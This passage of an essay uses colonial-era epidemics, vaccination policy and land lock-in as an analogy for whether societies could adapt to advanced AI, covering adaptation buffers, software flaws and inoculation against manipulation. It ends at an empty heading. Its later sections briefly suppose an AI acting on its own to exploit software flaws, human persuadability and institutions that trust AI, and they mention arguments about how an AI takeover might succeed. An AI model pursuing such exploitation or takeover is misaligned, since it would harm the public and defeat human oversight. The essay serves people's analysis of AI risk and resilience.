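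Pearson's explanation is political. She finds that every tribe that received the vaccine had a treaty favourable to the United States. The Mandans, Hidatsas and Arikaras also had treaties, but each opened with an accusation of hostile acts by the tribe. The Assiniboines, Crees and Blackfeet had no treaty until 1851. In an 1826 article, Cass had also described the peoples of the upper Missouri as beyond the influence of civilization.

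Pearson infers the rule from this suggestive pattern, but Cass's general order on vaccination included no such condition. ND Studies' *Section 2*, part of a North Dakota history course, goes beyond the evidence by reporting that Cass gave the treaty reason himself. It also prints the start of the Mandan treaty, which blames "some restless men" of the tribe and then forgives them. Hostility alone did not disqualify a tribe. Cass set aside $200 for the Sauks and Foxes, some of whom fought the United States that same summer under the Sauk leader Black Hawk, and *An Empire of Remedy* says that the programme reached both friendly and hostile peoples.

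Smithsonian Magazine's *Tribal Fever* suggests that Cass did not want to help peoples who favoured the British. But *An Empire of Remedy* argues that American officials offered vaccine partly to win Native peoples away from Britain and Mexico, and the University of Pennsylvania describes the same motive. If that was the policy, the peoples closest to British traders should have been among the first vaccinated.

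The evidence rules out delay and lack of money, but it doesn't show which of the other motives mattered most to Cass. All of them reflect the government's expectation that it would lose very little if the upper Missouri peoples died. These peoples were not due for removal, lived far from the settlers who feared infection, and seemed to offer little trade, so concern for their welfare was the only reason left to vaccinate them.

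### The epidemic on the upper Missouri

In the spring of 1837, the steamboat *St. Peter's* started up the Missouri with smallpox on board. Access Genealogy's *1837 Smallpox Epidemic* reproduces an account in which a crew member fell ill above Fort Leavenworth with what people took for measles. By the time the boat reached Council Bluffs, they knew it was smallpox. Runners went two days ahead to warn the villages, but the disease broke out among the Mandans around mid-July.

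Sources differ on how many Mandans survived, but all describe a near-total loss. ND Studies' *Section 3* gives about 2,000 people in the spring and 138 in October, a loss of 93 percent. Access Genealogy gives 1,600 and 31, a loss of 98 percent. Dura (2021) puts Mandan deaths at 90 percent and says that half of the Hidatsas and Arikaras died, while according to ND Studies the Arikaras may have lost two thirds. The lowest counts may leave out Mandans who had moved in with neighbouring peoples. Bloch Rubin's remark that the epidemic "fully eradicated" the unvaccinated tribes is wrong, since descendants of all three peoples still live in North Dakota.

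A smallpox epidemic that ended in 1782 had reduced the Mandans and Hidatsas by three quarters, and another in 1801 killed fewer people, perhaps because survivors of the first were still immune. By 1837 most Mandans were too young to have lived through either. The earlier calculation for a disease that returns after 40 years gives a death toll of 24 percent. Even if every Mandan had caught smallpox, a death rate of 30 percent among the sick could not have killed 90 percent of the people. Crowded villages and constant contact with the trading post help explain why nearly everyone fell ill, but not why so few recovered. The most likely reason is that nobody was well enough to bring food and water, as Neel saw among the Yanomami.

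According to ND Studies, the tribes south of the Mandan villages were fairly well protected. That is plausible even though Martin had vaccinated only about half of the people he saw. If half of a population was immune in 1832 and births replaced 4 percent of it each year, as in the earlier examples, about 59 percent would have been susceptible in 1837. With an R0 of 5 and a 30 percent death rate, an outbreak would then have killed about 17 percent of the population, compared with 30 percent if nobody had been immune. Better nursing would probably have lowered the toll further.

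*The Vaccination of Indians*, a short medical notice from 1860, contradicts this. It cites government reports that 17,200 Sioux died in 1837–38, which would mean vaccination had done the Sioux little good. But no other account here describes a loss on that scale among them, and the number may cover several peoples.

In January 1838 Carey Harris, who had succeeded Herring as commissioner, wrote an angry letter demanding to know why he had first read of the epidemic in the newspapers. *Commissioner Harris's Angry Letter* (Varvel 2022) quotes his claim that his office would have "promptly furnished" the means of prevention if anyone had told him in time. Harris apparently did not know that his office had refused to send a doctor five years earlier.

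William Fulkerson, the Mandans' subagent, was the official closest to them. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a letter in which he warned that smallpox might wipe out the Mandans and Arikaras. His superior, William Clark, told Harris that the letter was bogus and that Fulkerson was repeating what he had heard in St. Louis. Pearson accepts that Fulkerson had not been near the Mandan agency since before the epidemic.

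Harris quickly sent money and vaccine, which Pilcher used to vaccinate about 3,000 people. Nearly all of them were Sioux, and most lived downriver from the worst losses. After that, the government usually vaccinated only after an epidemic had begun. It appointed travelling vaccinators in 1858, and the first of them worked in the upper Missouri agency. By 1860 vaccination had stopped again because the money had run out.

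### The Hudson's Bay Company in the same epidemic

The epidemic also spread north into what is now western Canada, where the British Hudson's Bay Company controlled most of the fur trade. The historian Paul Hackett's *Averting Disaster* (2004) and work by the geographer Arthur Ray examine the company's response. In the autumn of 1837 William Todd, a company doctor and trader at Fort Pelly in present-day Saskatchewan, heard rumours of a deadly disease to the south. He suspected smallpox and began vaccinating the Cree who came to the post. He also gave some of them vaccine and taught them to vaccinate others. Other company posts joined the effort.

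Many Plains Cree communities escaped the worst of the epidemic. The Assiniboines and the Blackfoot, many of whom caught smallpox before any vaccine reached them, lost a large share of their people. This comparison doesn't isolate the vaccine's effect, because the Cree around Fort Pelly were also farther from the source and had more warning. Still, Hackett credits the company's vaccine with helping to stop the disease from spreading farther into the northern forests.

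The company had a commercial reason to act, because it depended on Native hunters for furs and on the plains peoples for much of the dried meat that fed its boat crews. It was also less restrictive than the American government about who could give the vaccine. In June 1832 Cass had forbidden anyone but a surgeon to vaccinate Native people, a rule that would have barred Todd's Cree vaccinators. The upper Missouri had year-round traders but no resident surgeon, so the rule would have made it harder to protect people there even without the order of 9 May.

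### Smallpox in British Columbia in 1862–63

A trading company's interest in its suppliers did not protect them permanently. In March 1862, more than sixty years after Jenner's discovery, a ship from San Francisco brought smallpox to Victoria, on Vancouver Island. Many Indigenous people from farther north, including Haida and Tsimshian, were camped around the town, where they traded and worked.

Doctors in Victoria had vaccine, and one of them, John Helmcken of the Hudson's Bay Company, vaccinated several hundred Indigenous people. These included many of the local Songhees, who then withdrew to a nearby island and lost few lives. Missionaries vaccinated others along the coast and the Fraser River. But the authorities mainly expelled the people living in the northern camps. Police burned shelters, a gunboat accompanied some of the canoes north, and the travellers took the infection home.

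A common estimate is that about 14,000 people died on the coast between Victoria and Alaska, roughly half of the Indigenous population there. The disease also spread inland and killed many more. Historians disagree about whether officials meant to spread it or acted out of fear and indifference. Either way, expelling infected people instead of quarantining them carried the disease to places it had not yet reached. Colonists in Victoria had far better access to the same vaccine, so the epidemic widened the disease disadvantage.

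### Native demand and distrust

Some Native people sought vaccination without government persuasion. Reed (2020), in *so as not to endanger their health*, reports that the Cherokees were looking for doctors who offered cowpox by 1806, and that they sent away a doctor who came to perform variolation instead. In 1832 a group of Senecas and Shawnees from Lewistown, Ohio, refused to move west until they had been vaccinated. Archer (2023), in *Vaccination, Dispossession, and the Indigenous Interior*, disagrees with most historians and argues that the federal programme succeeded because Native nations wanted protection.

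Others refused vaccination. Pearson describes a group of Choctaws who turned it down before their removal because cholera worried them more. The Seminoles, who had fought removal, resented the doctors the government sent with them. Martin wrote that half the people he saw on the Missouri went unvaccinated because they knew their neighbours had caught smallpox from white people and feared he might have come to give it to them. Herring had Martin's report, but he told Congress that only the Kansas tribe had shown any opposition, and he blamed a trader for that.

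Native people also had practical reasons for caution. ND Studies mentions babies who fell ill after unsterile vaccinations and children who caught smallpox because their vaccinations had failed. The Lewistown group's vaccinations failed too, and nobody noticed in time. Letting a vaccinator in could also expose a tribe to surveillance. In the 1860s H. T. Ketcham, a government vaccinator, wrote that Native people on the plains received him with kindness. But he reported where the tribes were and what they planned, and Governor John Evans of Colorado, who wanted to control or destroy the tribes, read his reports.

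Distrust and exclusion both left people without protection, but distrust was easier to overcome. Martin expected the fear to fade once people saw their vaccinated neighbours stay well. Seeing this could not have helped the Mandans, because others had decided to exclude them, and they probably did not know about the decision. Varvel (2021) lists the presents the government sent to their village in these years, which included tobacco, gunpowder and corn hoes but no vaccine.

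The discovery of a remedy therefore set only the earliest date at which a people could become safe. The Cherokees could seek out the vaccine within eight years of Jenner's publication because they had money for doctors and knew what to ask for. Some of the Cree could protect one another because Todd had given them vaccine and taught them how to use it. Peoples without such means had to hope that the officials who controlled the vaccine would gain something by sharing it. The Mandans still had no vaccine 39 years after Jenner described it. A similar problem could arise if AI developers give defensive tools only to chosen users.

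## Whether closing the gap changed who held power

Remedies saved lives and populations recovered, but often only after colonizers had taken over the land and the courts. One view is that a people could not win back what it had lost at its weakest, even when its numbers later grew. The other is that peoples who held territory long enough to adapt to the new diseases, and to horses and guns, kept their power or regained it.

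The table compares six cases. Nobody has dated the end of exceptional deaths for each of these peoples, so the table uses the population low point as a proxy.

| People | Conquest or main loss of land | Population low point | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | Conquest in 1521, colonial land titles from 1570 | About 1650 | Spanish rule until 1821, large estates until after 1910 |
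| Andes | 1532–72 | About 1620, or after 1720 | Failed rebellion in 1780–83, Spanish rule until 1824 |
| Pueblos | 1598, and again in 1692–96 | Uncertain, probably after 1700 | Twelve years of independence, then milder Spanish rule |
| Mapuche | 1861–83 | Uncertain, probably before 1800 | Independence for more than 250 years, then Chilean rule |
| Comanche | 1867–75 | About 1900 | Dominance on the southern plains, then a reservation |
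| Māori | Mainly from the 1860s | 1896 | British rule, with some land and compensation returned since the 1990s |

Only the Mapuche probably reached their low point before they lost their independence. The order of the dates is weaker evidence for lock-in than it seems, because conquest can itself delay the low point. How each people lost or kept power is better evidence.

### How depopulation moved land in central Mexico

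The clearest case of lock-in is Mexico. *Labor scarcity, land tenure, and historical legacy* (Sellars and Alix-Garcia, 2018) concludes that the collapse of the Indigenous population there helped create a landowning class that dominated the country for centuries.

At first the Spanish had little need to own land, because the *encomienda* gave a colonist the right to tribute and labour from particular villages. As the villages emptied, the tribute shrank and colonists turned to farming instead. Within 50 years of the conquest, the *encomienda* had almost disappeared from central Mexico. The government granted colonists "unoccupied" land, much of which epidemics had emptied, and freed more by forcing survivors to resettle elsewhere. Villages that had kept their people could contest a colonist's claim in court, which could cost him a great deal. From 1570 a titling programme gave legal protection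 to those who had acquired land, so when Indigenous numbers grew again in the seventeenth century, villagers found it hard to challenge the earlier seizures.

A shortage of workers helped survivors in Europe after the Black Death, but Sellars and Alix-Garcia argue that it had the opposite effect in Mexico because landowners had the political power to coerce labour. Owners took the fields around their estates, or *haciendas*, which left the neighbours no way to live except by working for them. Debts then tied many families to the estates.

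To test the argument, Sellars and Alix-Garcia compared counts of tribute payers in 1570 and 1650. Where the population had fallen more steeply, more rural people lived on haciendas before the Revolution of 1910, and the government redistributed more land afterwards. Poor soil or some other local condition could have caused both the deaths and the large estates, so they also used rainfall records from tree rings. An epidemic in the 1570s, which roughly halved the Indigenous population, followed several years of drought and then a wet period. Those weather patterns predict where the population fell, and Sellars and Alix-Garcia argue that the weather affected land ownership only through that decline.

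The method is reasonable, but it measures the effect of depopulation from any cause. Researchers believe that rodents carried the germ behind this epidemic, and the germ may have been native to Mexico. If so, some of the land changed owners because of deaths that the disease disadvantage did not cause.

The estates of 1910 were also partly a product of the nineteenth century. A law of 1856 limited communal landholding, and railways and export farming made land more valuable, so estate owners seized millions more hectares. Perhaps half of the rural population lived on estates on the eve of the Revolution, though historians dispute the figure. The land reform that followed continued until 1991, and the communal holdings it created now cover more than half of the country. Lock-in had lasted about 260 years after the population reached its lowest point, and a revolution ended it.

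The hacienda system's effects on living standards are less clear. Arias and Flores-Peregrina (2023) found that places in central Mexico near a former hacienda had higher literacy and lower poverty throughout the twentieth century than similar places farther away. They attribute this to the estates' links with mining and trade. This is evidence against the idea that haciendas simply left poverty behind, but it doesn't change who controlled the land before 1910.

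### Rebellion in the Andes after numbers recovered

Spain took longer to secure the Andes. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532, but an independent Inca state survived at Vilcabamba until 1572. In the 1570s the viceroy Francisco de Toledo moved more than a million people into planned towns and organized a labour draft for the silver mines. The population was still falling throughout this period.

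By the late eighteenth century, the Indigenous population had been growing for decades. In 1780 José Gabriel Condorcanqui, who took the name Túpac Amaru II after the last Inca ruler, began a rebellion near Cuzco that spread into present-day Bolivia. Rebels besieged Cuzco and La Paz, and about 100,000 people died, by a common estimate. The revolt shows that population recovery could make it possible to challenge Spanish rule again. But Spain won, largely because the Crown had spent two centuries building ties with Indigenous nobles, several of whom brought thousands of their own people to fight on its side.

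Indigenous people remained largely excluded from power even after their population recovered and Spanish rule ended. When Spanish rule ended in 1824, power passed mainly to families of Spanish descent. Literacy requirements kept most Indigenous people from voting in Bolivia until 1952 and in Peru until 1979. Indigenous people were the majority for most of Bolivia's history, but the country's first Indigenous president, Evo Morales, did not take office until 2006.

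### Pueblos, Mapuche and Comanche

The Pueblos of New Mexico overthrew Spanish rule while their population was still falling. They may have numbered 60,000 when Juan de Oñate founded a Spanish colony among them in 1598. By 1680 epidemics, drought, hunger and raids had reduced them to about 17,000. That August, villages speaking several different languages revolted together, killed about 400 colonists and missionaries, and drove about 2,000 others south to El Paso.

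The Pueblos succeeded because they still outnumbered the colonists about six to one and had planned the attack in secret. Spain returned in 1692, after their alliance had broken up, and defeated a second revolt in 1696. But it did not restore the *encomienda*, and missionaries interfered less with Pueblo religion. Nineteen Pueblos in New Mexico still govern themselves on part of their old territory.

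The Mapuche of southern Chile held out much longer. The Spanish built towns in their country in the 1550s, and epidemics soon followed. In 1598 Mapuche fighters killed the Spanish governor, and within six years Spain had lost all seven of its towns south of the Biobío River. A treaty of 1641 recognized the river as a frontier. The Mapuche had learned to fight on horseback, and they had no capital or emperor for an invader to capture. Their country also had little silver to justify the cost of a long war.

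The Chilean army occupied Mapuche territory between 1861 and 1883 and left the Mapuche with reserves covering about a twentieth of it. Their worst epidemics were long past, and they had had more than two centuries to acquire immunity and rebuild. That time should have favoured them if disease had been the main obstacle. But the Chilean state had grown faster than they had, and by then it had about two million people, modern rifles, railways and the telegraph.

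The Comanche came to dominate the southern plains during the eighteenth century. Horses let them hunt bison and raid over great distances, and they increased their numbers by taking in captives. Smallpox hit them in 1780–81 and several times afterwards, but in the 1830s and 1840s they were still raiding deep into Mexico. Their population may have reached 40,000 before the 1780–81 epidemic. By 1875, when the last bands surrendered to the United States Army, about 1,500 remained.

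Disease was one reason for that decline, along with hunger as drought and commercial hunters destroyed the bison. But Texas alone grew from about 213,000 people in 1850 to about 819,000 in 1870. Even at their peak population, the Comanche would have been outnumbered twenty to one by Texans. Without the epidemics they might have held out longer or obtained a better treaty, but they could hardly have stopped settlement on that scale.

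These three cases are evidence against the idea that the disease gap decided who ruled. The Pueblos regained power before their population recovered. The Mapuche lost power even though their population had probably recovered by then. Holding territory gave the Mapuche time to build a cavalry and the Comanche time to build a trading and raiding economy, but it did not guarantee that they would keep up with their neighbours.

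### Settler numbers in New Zealand

New Zealand's population figures are good enough to separate the effects of population loss and immigration. In 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, there were about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers. In 1896, when the Māori population was at its lowest, there were about 42,000 Māori and 700,000 settlers.

| | 1840 | 1896 | Change |
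|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 80,000 | 42,000 | Roughly halved |
| Settlers | 2,000 | 700,000 | 350 times as many |
| Settlers per Māori | 0.025 | 17 | About 670 times as many |

If the Māori population had not fallen at all, settlers would still have outnumbered Māori by almost nine to one in 1896. War and hunger also contributed to the halving of the Māori population, so disease explains even less of the change in the ratio. Epidemics weakened Māori communities, but immigration did far more to end their majority.

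The settlers' government was quick to use that majority. During the wars of the 1860s it confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land, and from 1865 a land court converted shared holdings into individual titles that settlers could buy. By 1896, when the Māori population reached its lowest point, Māori had lost most of their land.

The Māori population recovered strongly in the twentieth century, though Māori remained less than a fifth of New Zealand's people. In 1975 Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims under the treaty, and governments have since paid compensation and returned some land. Law and politics have loosened the lock-in of settler power. Population growth helped Māori press their claims, but they also had a treaty to base them on, which many other colonized peoples lacked.

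### Yellow fever as a defence in the Caribbean

In the Caribbean, disease often worked against European armies. The historian J. R. McNeill argued this in *Mosquito Empires* (2010) and summarized it in a lecture, *Mosquito Revolutions* (2013). Yellow fever came from Africa and became important in the region around the 1640s, as sugar plantations spread. The mosquito that carries it breeds in stored water, which port cities kept in cisterns and barrels. Plantations added thousands of clay sugar pots that filled with rain when not in use.

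Yellow fever is usually mild in small children and leaves them immune for life, but it can kill half or more of the adults who catch it. People who grew up in the region were therefore mostly safe, while soldiers newly arrived from Europe were not. McNeill thinks inherited immunity probably contributed little to this difference.

For more than a century this protection mainly helped Spain, the colonial power already there. At Cartagena in 1741, yellow fever killed some 6,000 of the 9,000 men in a British force and helped end the siege. The British captured Havana in 1762, partly because an unusually dry summer limited the epidemic, but they lost too many men to follow up the victory.

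Yellow fever later helped people who were fighting their own rulers. After enslaved people rose in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791, Britain sent 23,000 soldiers and lost 15,000 of them to the fever. France then sent more than 60,000, of whom more than 50,000 died of disease and about 1,000 in combat, and the colony became independent Haiti in 1804. The rebel leader Toussaint Louverture had counted on the fever, writing to one of his generals in 1802 that they were waiting for the rainy season to "rid us of our enemies". In Venezuela, more than 90 percent of a Spanish army of 17,000 died, fewer than 3 percent in battle.

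Few of the people this protected were descended from those Columbus had met. Most of Toussaint's soldiers had been born in Africa, and colonization had destroyed most of the islands' Indigenous population long before. Immunity protected anyone who had grown up with the disease, including both those who defended an empire and those who fought to leave it.

McNeill also describes how an army deliberately closed a disease gap during the American War of Independence. Many American soldiers had never had smallpox, so George Washington ordered variolation for the Continental Army. British troops in South Carolina suffered badly from malaria, and the bark that could treat it was scarce and expensive. When Lord Cornwallis surrendered at Yorktown in 1781, more than half of his army was dead or sick. Washington could protect his soldiers in time because he knew about variolation and had the authority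 to impose it.

How far disease decided these wars is open to dispute. In Hamblin, Brady and colleagues' *Roundtable Review of Mosquito Empires* (2011), the historian Paul Sutter accepts that yellow fever and malaria mattered greatly, but finds much of the detail speculative. He asks whether differences in immunity really explain why the British fell ill more often than the Americans in 1781. He also points out that how disease helped the Haitian Revolution is a narrower question than why the revolution succeeded. McNeill's claim is modest enough to withstand these objections, since he writes that the diseases "governed the probabilities of success and failure" in military expeditions. The rebels still had to avoid decisive battles and stay in the field until the fever season.

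The protection ended in the early twentieth century, once doctors had shown that mosquitoes carried yellow fever and governments had learned to control them. A vaccine followed in the 1930s. Sutter notes that the United States then used disease control to justify new interventions. American marines occupied Haiti in 1915 and stayed for 19 years without losses on the scale that had destroyed the French army. Mosquito control prevented what would once have been enormous losses, but it did not cause the occupation, since Haiti was also politically divided and much weaker than the United States.

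### Quinine and the conquest of Africa

West Africa had been even more dangerous to Europeans. In *The White Man's Grave* (1961), the historian Philip Curtin estimates that in the late eighteenth century, usually 300 to 700 of every thousand newcomers died in their first year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. Among survivors, 80 to 120 per thousand died each year after that. Africans who survived childhood had strong protection against malaria as long as they kept being reinfected, but many children died while acquiring that protection.

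Europeans already had a partial remedy. British doctors had known since the seventeenth century that cinchona bark, the source of quinine, could treat fevers. In 1768 the physician James Lind recommended regular doses for people who had already had one attack. But the bark works against malaria and not yellow fever, and doctors did not distinguish the two. After it failed in a yellow fever epidemic in Grenada in the 1790s, many doctors replaced it with bleeding and mercury. Some patients in West Africa lost more than 100 ounces of blood, over half of what the body holds. By abandoning the bark, doctors probably made Europeans more vulnerable in the early nineteenth century.

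Quinine came back into use from the 1840s. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. The Europeans on an 1854 expedition took quinine daily and all survived. Europeans then conquered nearly all of Africa between about 1880 and 1914. Daniel Headrick and other historians argue that controlling malaria helped make the conquest possible. Matthew Barnett used the same history in his argument with Kokotajlo.

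*Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983) argues that the fall in European deaths was a result of French conquest rather than a cause of it. The French used surprisingly little quinine even in the early twentieth century, and many of their soldiers still died of malaria, yet their empire grew steadily. They increasingly fought with African troops, recruiting men in one conquered territory to take the next, so fewer Europeans fought and fewer died. Once France controlled a colony, better housing and transport made it healthier for Europeans. In Algeria the death rate fell from 77 per thousand in 1837–47 to 11 in 1892.

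Curtin's *Disease and empire* (1998) supports part of this account. European soldiers' death rates fell by nearly 90 percent between about 1815 and 1914, but mainly in barracks. On campaign, especially in the tropics, soldiers still died of disease at rates as high as ever. Quinine and better sanitation probably helped Europeans hold territory more than they helped them take it. They may also have made governments and officials more willing to go.

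The French method also shows that defenders' immunity could help an invader. Africans' resistance to malaria had helped keep Europeans near the coast for centuries, but once France could pay or compel African men to fight, the same resistance kept its armies in the field. France did not always need resistant troops to win. In 1895 it conquered Madagascar even though disease killed thousands of its soldiers, while combat killed only a few dozen. Losses on that scale had helped defeat France in Saint-Domingue, where it faced a determined army that knew to wait for disease to weaken the French.

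Rifles, artillery, steamships and rivalries between African states all contributed to the conquest, so historians cannot isolate the effect of quinine. Ethiopia kept its independence by defeating an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, in highlands where malaria offered little protection. Its army had about 100,000 men, many with modern rifles.

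## The case that human vulnerability to AI would be temporary

Just as colonized peoples had to overcome each disease separately, people would probably have to correct several weaknesses before they were safe from AI. There are at least four, and some would be much easier to correct than others.

| Weakness | How a society can correct it | Why the correction is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | Developers find and fix them, and users install the fix | New code brings new flaws, and many users update late |
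| Susceptibility to persuasion | People learn how manipulation works, or use AI assistants that check claims | The training fades, and the assistant must be trustworthy |
| Exposure to engineered pathogens | Cleaner indoor air, early detection, faster vaccines | Buildings and factories take years to change |
| Institutions that trust AI systems too readily | Human approval of major decisions, audits, a way to remove a system | Checking gets harder as AI does more of the work |

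A person using an AI system or an AI system acting on its own could exploit the first three. Most proposals for adapting to AI are designed to defend against human attackers, such as criminals and terrorists. They may not work against an AI that is more capable than the defenders and also makes the defenders' tools.

Kokotajlo and Barnett used the colonial record to argue about how an AI takeover might succeed. The main writers who expect people to adapt to AI use other precedents, such as road deaths, smoking and computer worms.

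### Preparing while a capability is still rare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that training the best model of the day costs more each year, but matching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper very quickly once somebody has reached it. For example, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

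A government can therefore keep a dangerous capability rare for a while, but not indefinitely. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. She argues that trying to restrict AI permanently would be just as invasive and would fail anyway.

She proposes instead to use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power companies secure their networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop drugs that work against many viruses.

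To give defenders more time, Toner suggests that developers delay the open release of new capabilities and that testers forecast dangerous ones earlier. Suppose testers see a capability coming six months before it appears, and anyone can download a comparable model a year after it does. Defenders then have 18 months to prepare. If hospitals need three years to replace their weakest systems, they will be exposed for the remaining 18 months. Delaying the open release by another year would cut that to six months.

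Toner largely accepts the objection that AI may advance too fast for this. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly turn models that people have already downloaded into much better hackers, leaving no buffer. She claims only that using whatever time is available works better than trying to restrict access to capabilities. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument, because people have long experience with criminals getting better tools but none with machines smarter than themselves.

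The Mandans' case suggests that having plenty of time does not help if the officials who control a defence choose not to share it. Toner does not discuss this further problem.

### What adaptation would consist of

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation means intervening in the last three steps, and they call these interventions avoidance, defence and remedy.

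For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so a thief cannot be sure which are real (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian collisions and smoking in Britain both rose and later fell. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce the collisions. These precedents show that societies can adapt to new dangers, but that adaptation can be slow. The paper itself says that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after people widely understood the harm. The comparison with smoking is also limited because hackers change their tactics when a government restricts them.

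According to the paper, some damage may also outlast its cause. For example, a sudden loss of jobs to AI could cause political instability that would be harder to deal with than the original job losses. Such damage could remain after a society had overcome its vulnerability to AI, just as the estates of central Mexico outlasted the population collapse.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts such measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to the next one. Measures against cyberattacks include strengthening logins, isolating infected computers from the rest of a network, restoring files from offline backups, and reporting incidents. Most of the examples come from hazards that did not involve AI. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well the measures would work against AI, so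 this part of the case still rests mostly on plans.

Funding is another difficulty, because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay for it. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. But the British government's AI Security Institute awarded at most £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while one data-centre project, Stargate, has pledges of $500 billion.

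Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how prepared a country is. They look at three things:

- **Vulnerability:** background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty, poor public health or heavy dependence on digital services.
- **Coping capacity:** what a country can use in an emergency, such as security specialists and medical stockpiles.
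- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures, such as training more specialists and screening DNA orders.

A trial on Australia identified several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices in government. It could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

The framework resembles the view that living conditions determined how many people an epidemic killed, although Gandhi and colleagues do not draw that parallel. In both, the same hazard does more harm to a poorer or more disrupted society. If that is right, human vulnerability to AI would not end everywhere at once, and rich countries might be fairly safe years before poor ones.

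### Software flaws

The case for a short period of vulnerability is strongest for software. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a "normal technology" whose economic effects arrive slowly, as organizations learn to use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare AI with earlier tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

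Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When worms began to spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to be at real risk from AI. Slow adoption restrains hospitals, but they concede that it does not restrain attackers, who don't need a committee's approval.

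The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what new abilities will emerge, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that well-defended systems are safer wherever an attack comes from, and that restricting AI would gain only a few months because open models follow closely behind. Their reply works for dangers that resemble known ones, but it is weaker for an ability nobody thought to defend against.

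Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more optimistic. In *d/acc* (2025), he recommends speeding up defensive technologies ahead of those that help people do harm. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, applies this idea to software. He argues that if only an attacker had a superhuman tool for finding flaws in code, the attacker would find many in the short term, but once everyone has such tools, developers can find the flaws before they release the code. He expects mistakes to persist in unimportant programs and where it is hard to work out what people want the code to do, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

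Faster repair could make software safer even if programmers make as many mistakes as before. Suppose they add 100 dangerous flaws a year to a widely used program, and take two years on average to find and fix each one. About 200 flaws are then open at any time. If AI cuts the average to five weeks, the number falls to about 10. New code keeps adding flaws, much as births keep adding people without immunity to a population. But software has an advantage over acquired immunity, because the next version of a program normally inherits earlier fixes.

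Some AI developers also expect defenders to gain in the end. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early use of a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company's researchers expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warned that attackers might benefit more during the transition. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the long-run forecast because it sells these models, but its warning about the transition goes against that interest.

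The main objection is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan call projects like Glasswing important but insufficient for this reason, and want governments to pay for security testing at places that cannot afford it. They doubt the United States government is currently good at this kind of work. Buterin's evidence for his optimism is also thin. It is mainly a decline in flaws per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool.

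### Warning people about manipulation

Psychologists have already tried to immunize people against persuasion. In the early 1960s, William McGuire proposed that people who first meet a weak version of a misleading argument, along with a rebuttal, should find it easier to resist a stronger version later. He called this inoculation theory, by analogy with vaccines. More recently, researchers have usually warned people about techniques, such as scapegoating or false choices, so that the protection covers more than one claim.

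The effects are real but small. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported a YouTube trial with about 22,600 users, some of whom saw a short video explaining a manipulation technique. Within about a day, those who saw it were roughly 5 percentage points better at recognizing the technique in a sample post. That gain could matter in a close election, but about 95 of every 100 viewers would have given the same answer without the video.

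The effects also fade. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied an online game in which players pretend to spread fake news. In experiments published in 2021, the benefit lasted at least three months among players who were tested repeatedly, but had mostly faded after two months among those who were not. In later experiments with more than 11,000 people, the effects of texts and videos lasted about a month, and those of the game lasted less. Reminders restored some of the effect, much as a booster dose would.

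Some critics think the games mainly teach suspicion. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several studies in 2023 and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Defenders of the method can answer that Roozenbeek's videos did help people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. We can't infer much from either side's results about an AI system that holds a long personal conversation and uses mostly true statements. People in the trials learned to recognize particular tricks, which such a system might not need.

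Buterin would therefore rely less on training and more on software. He wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices, act in their interests and warn them about manipulation. A person facing a very capable persuader would then have a slightly less capable analyst to help them. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. Buterin doubts that everyone would have such tools in time, but thinks it would help a lot if politicians, civil servants and key company staff did.

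The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on this kind of argument, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His point was that people often don't build technically possible defences in time. Buterin answers that some defences have a market, such as protection against scams, but agrees that such defences need far more effort.

### Cleaner air and faster vaccines

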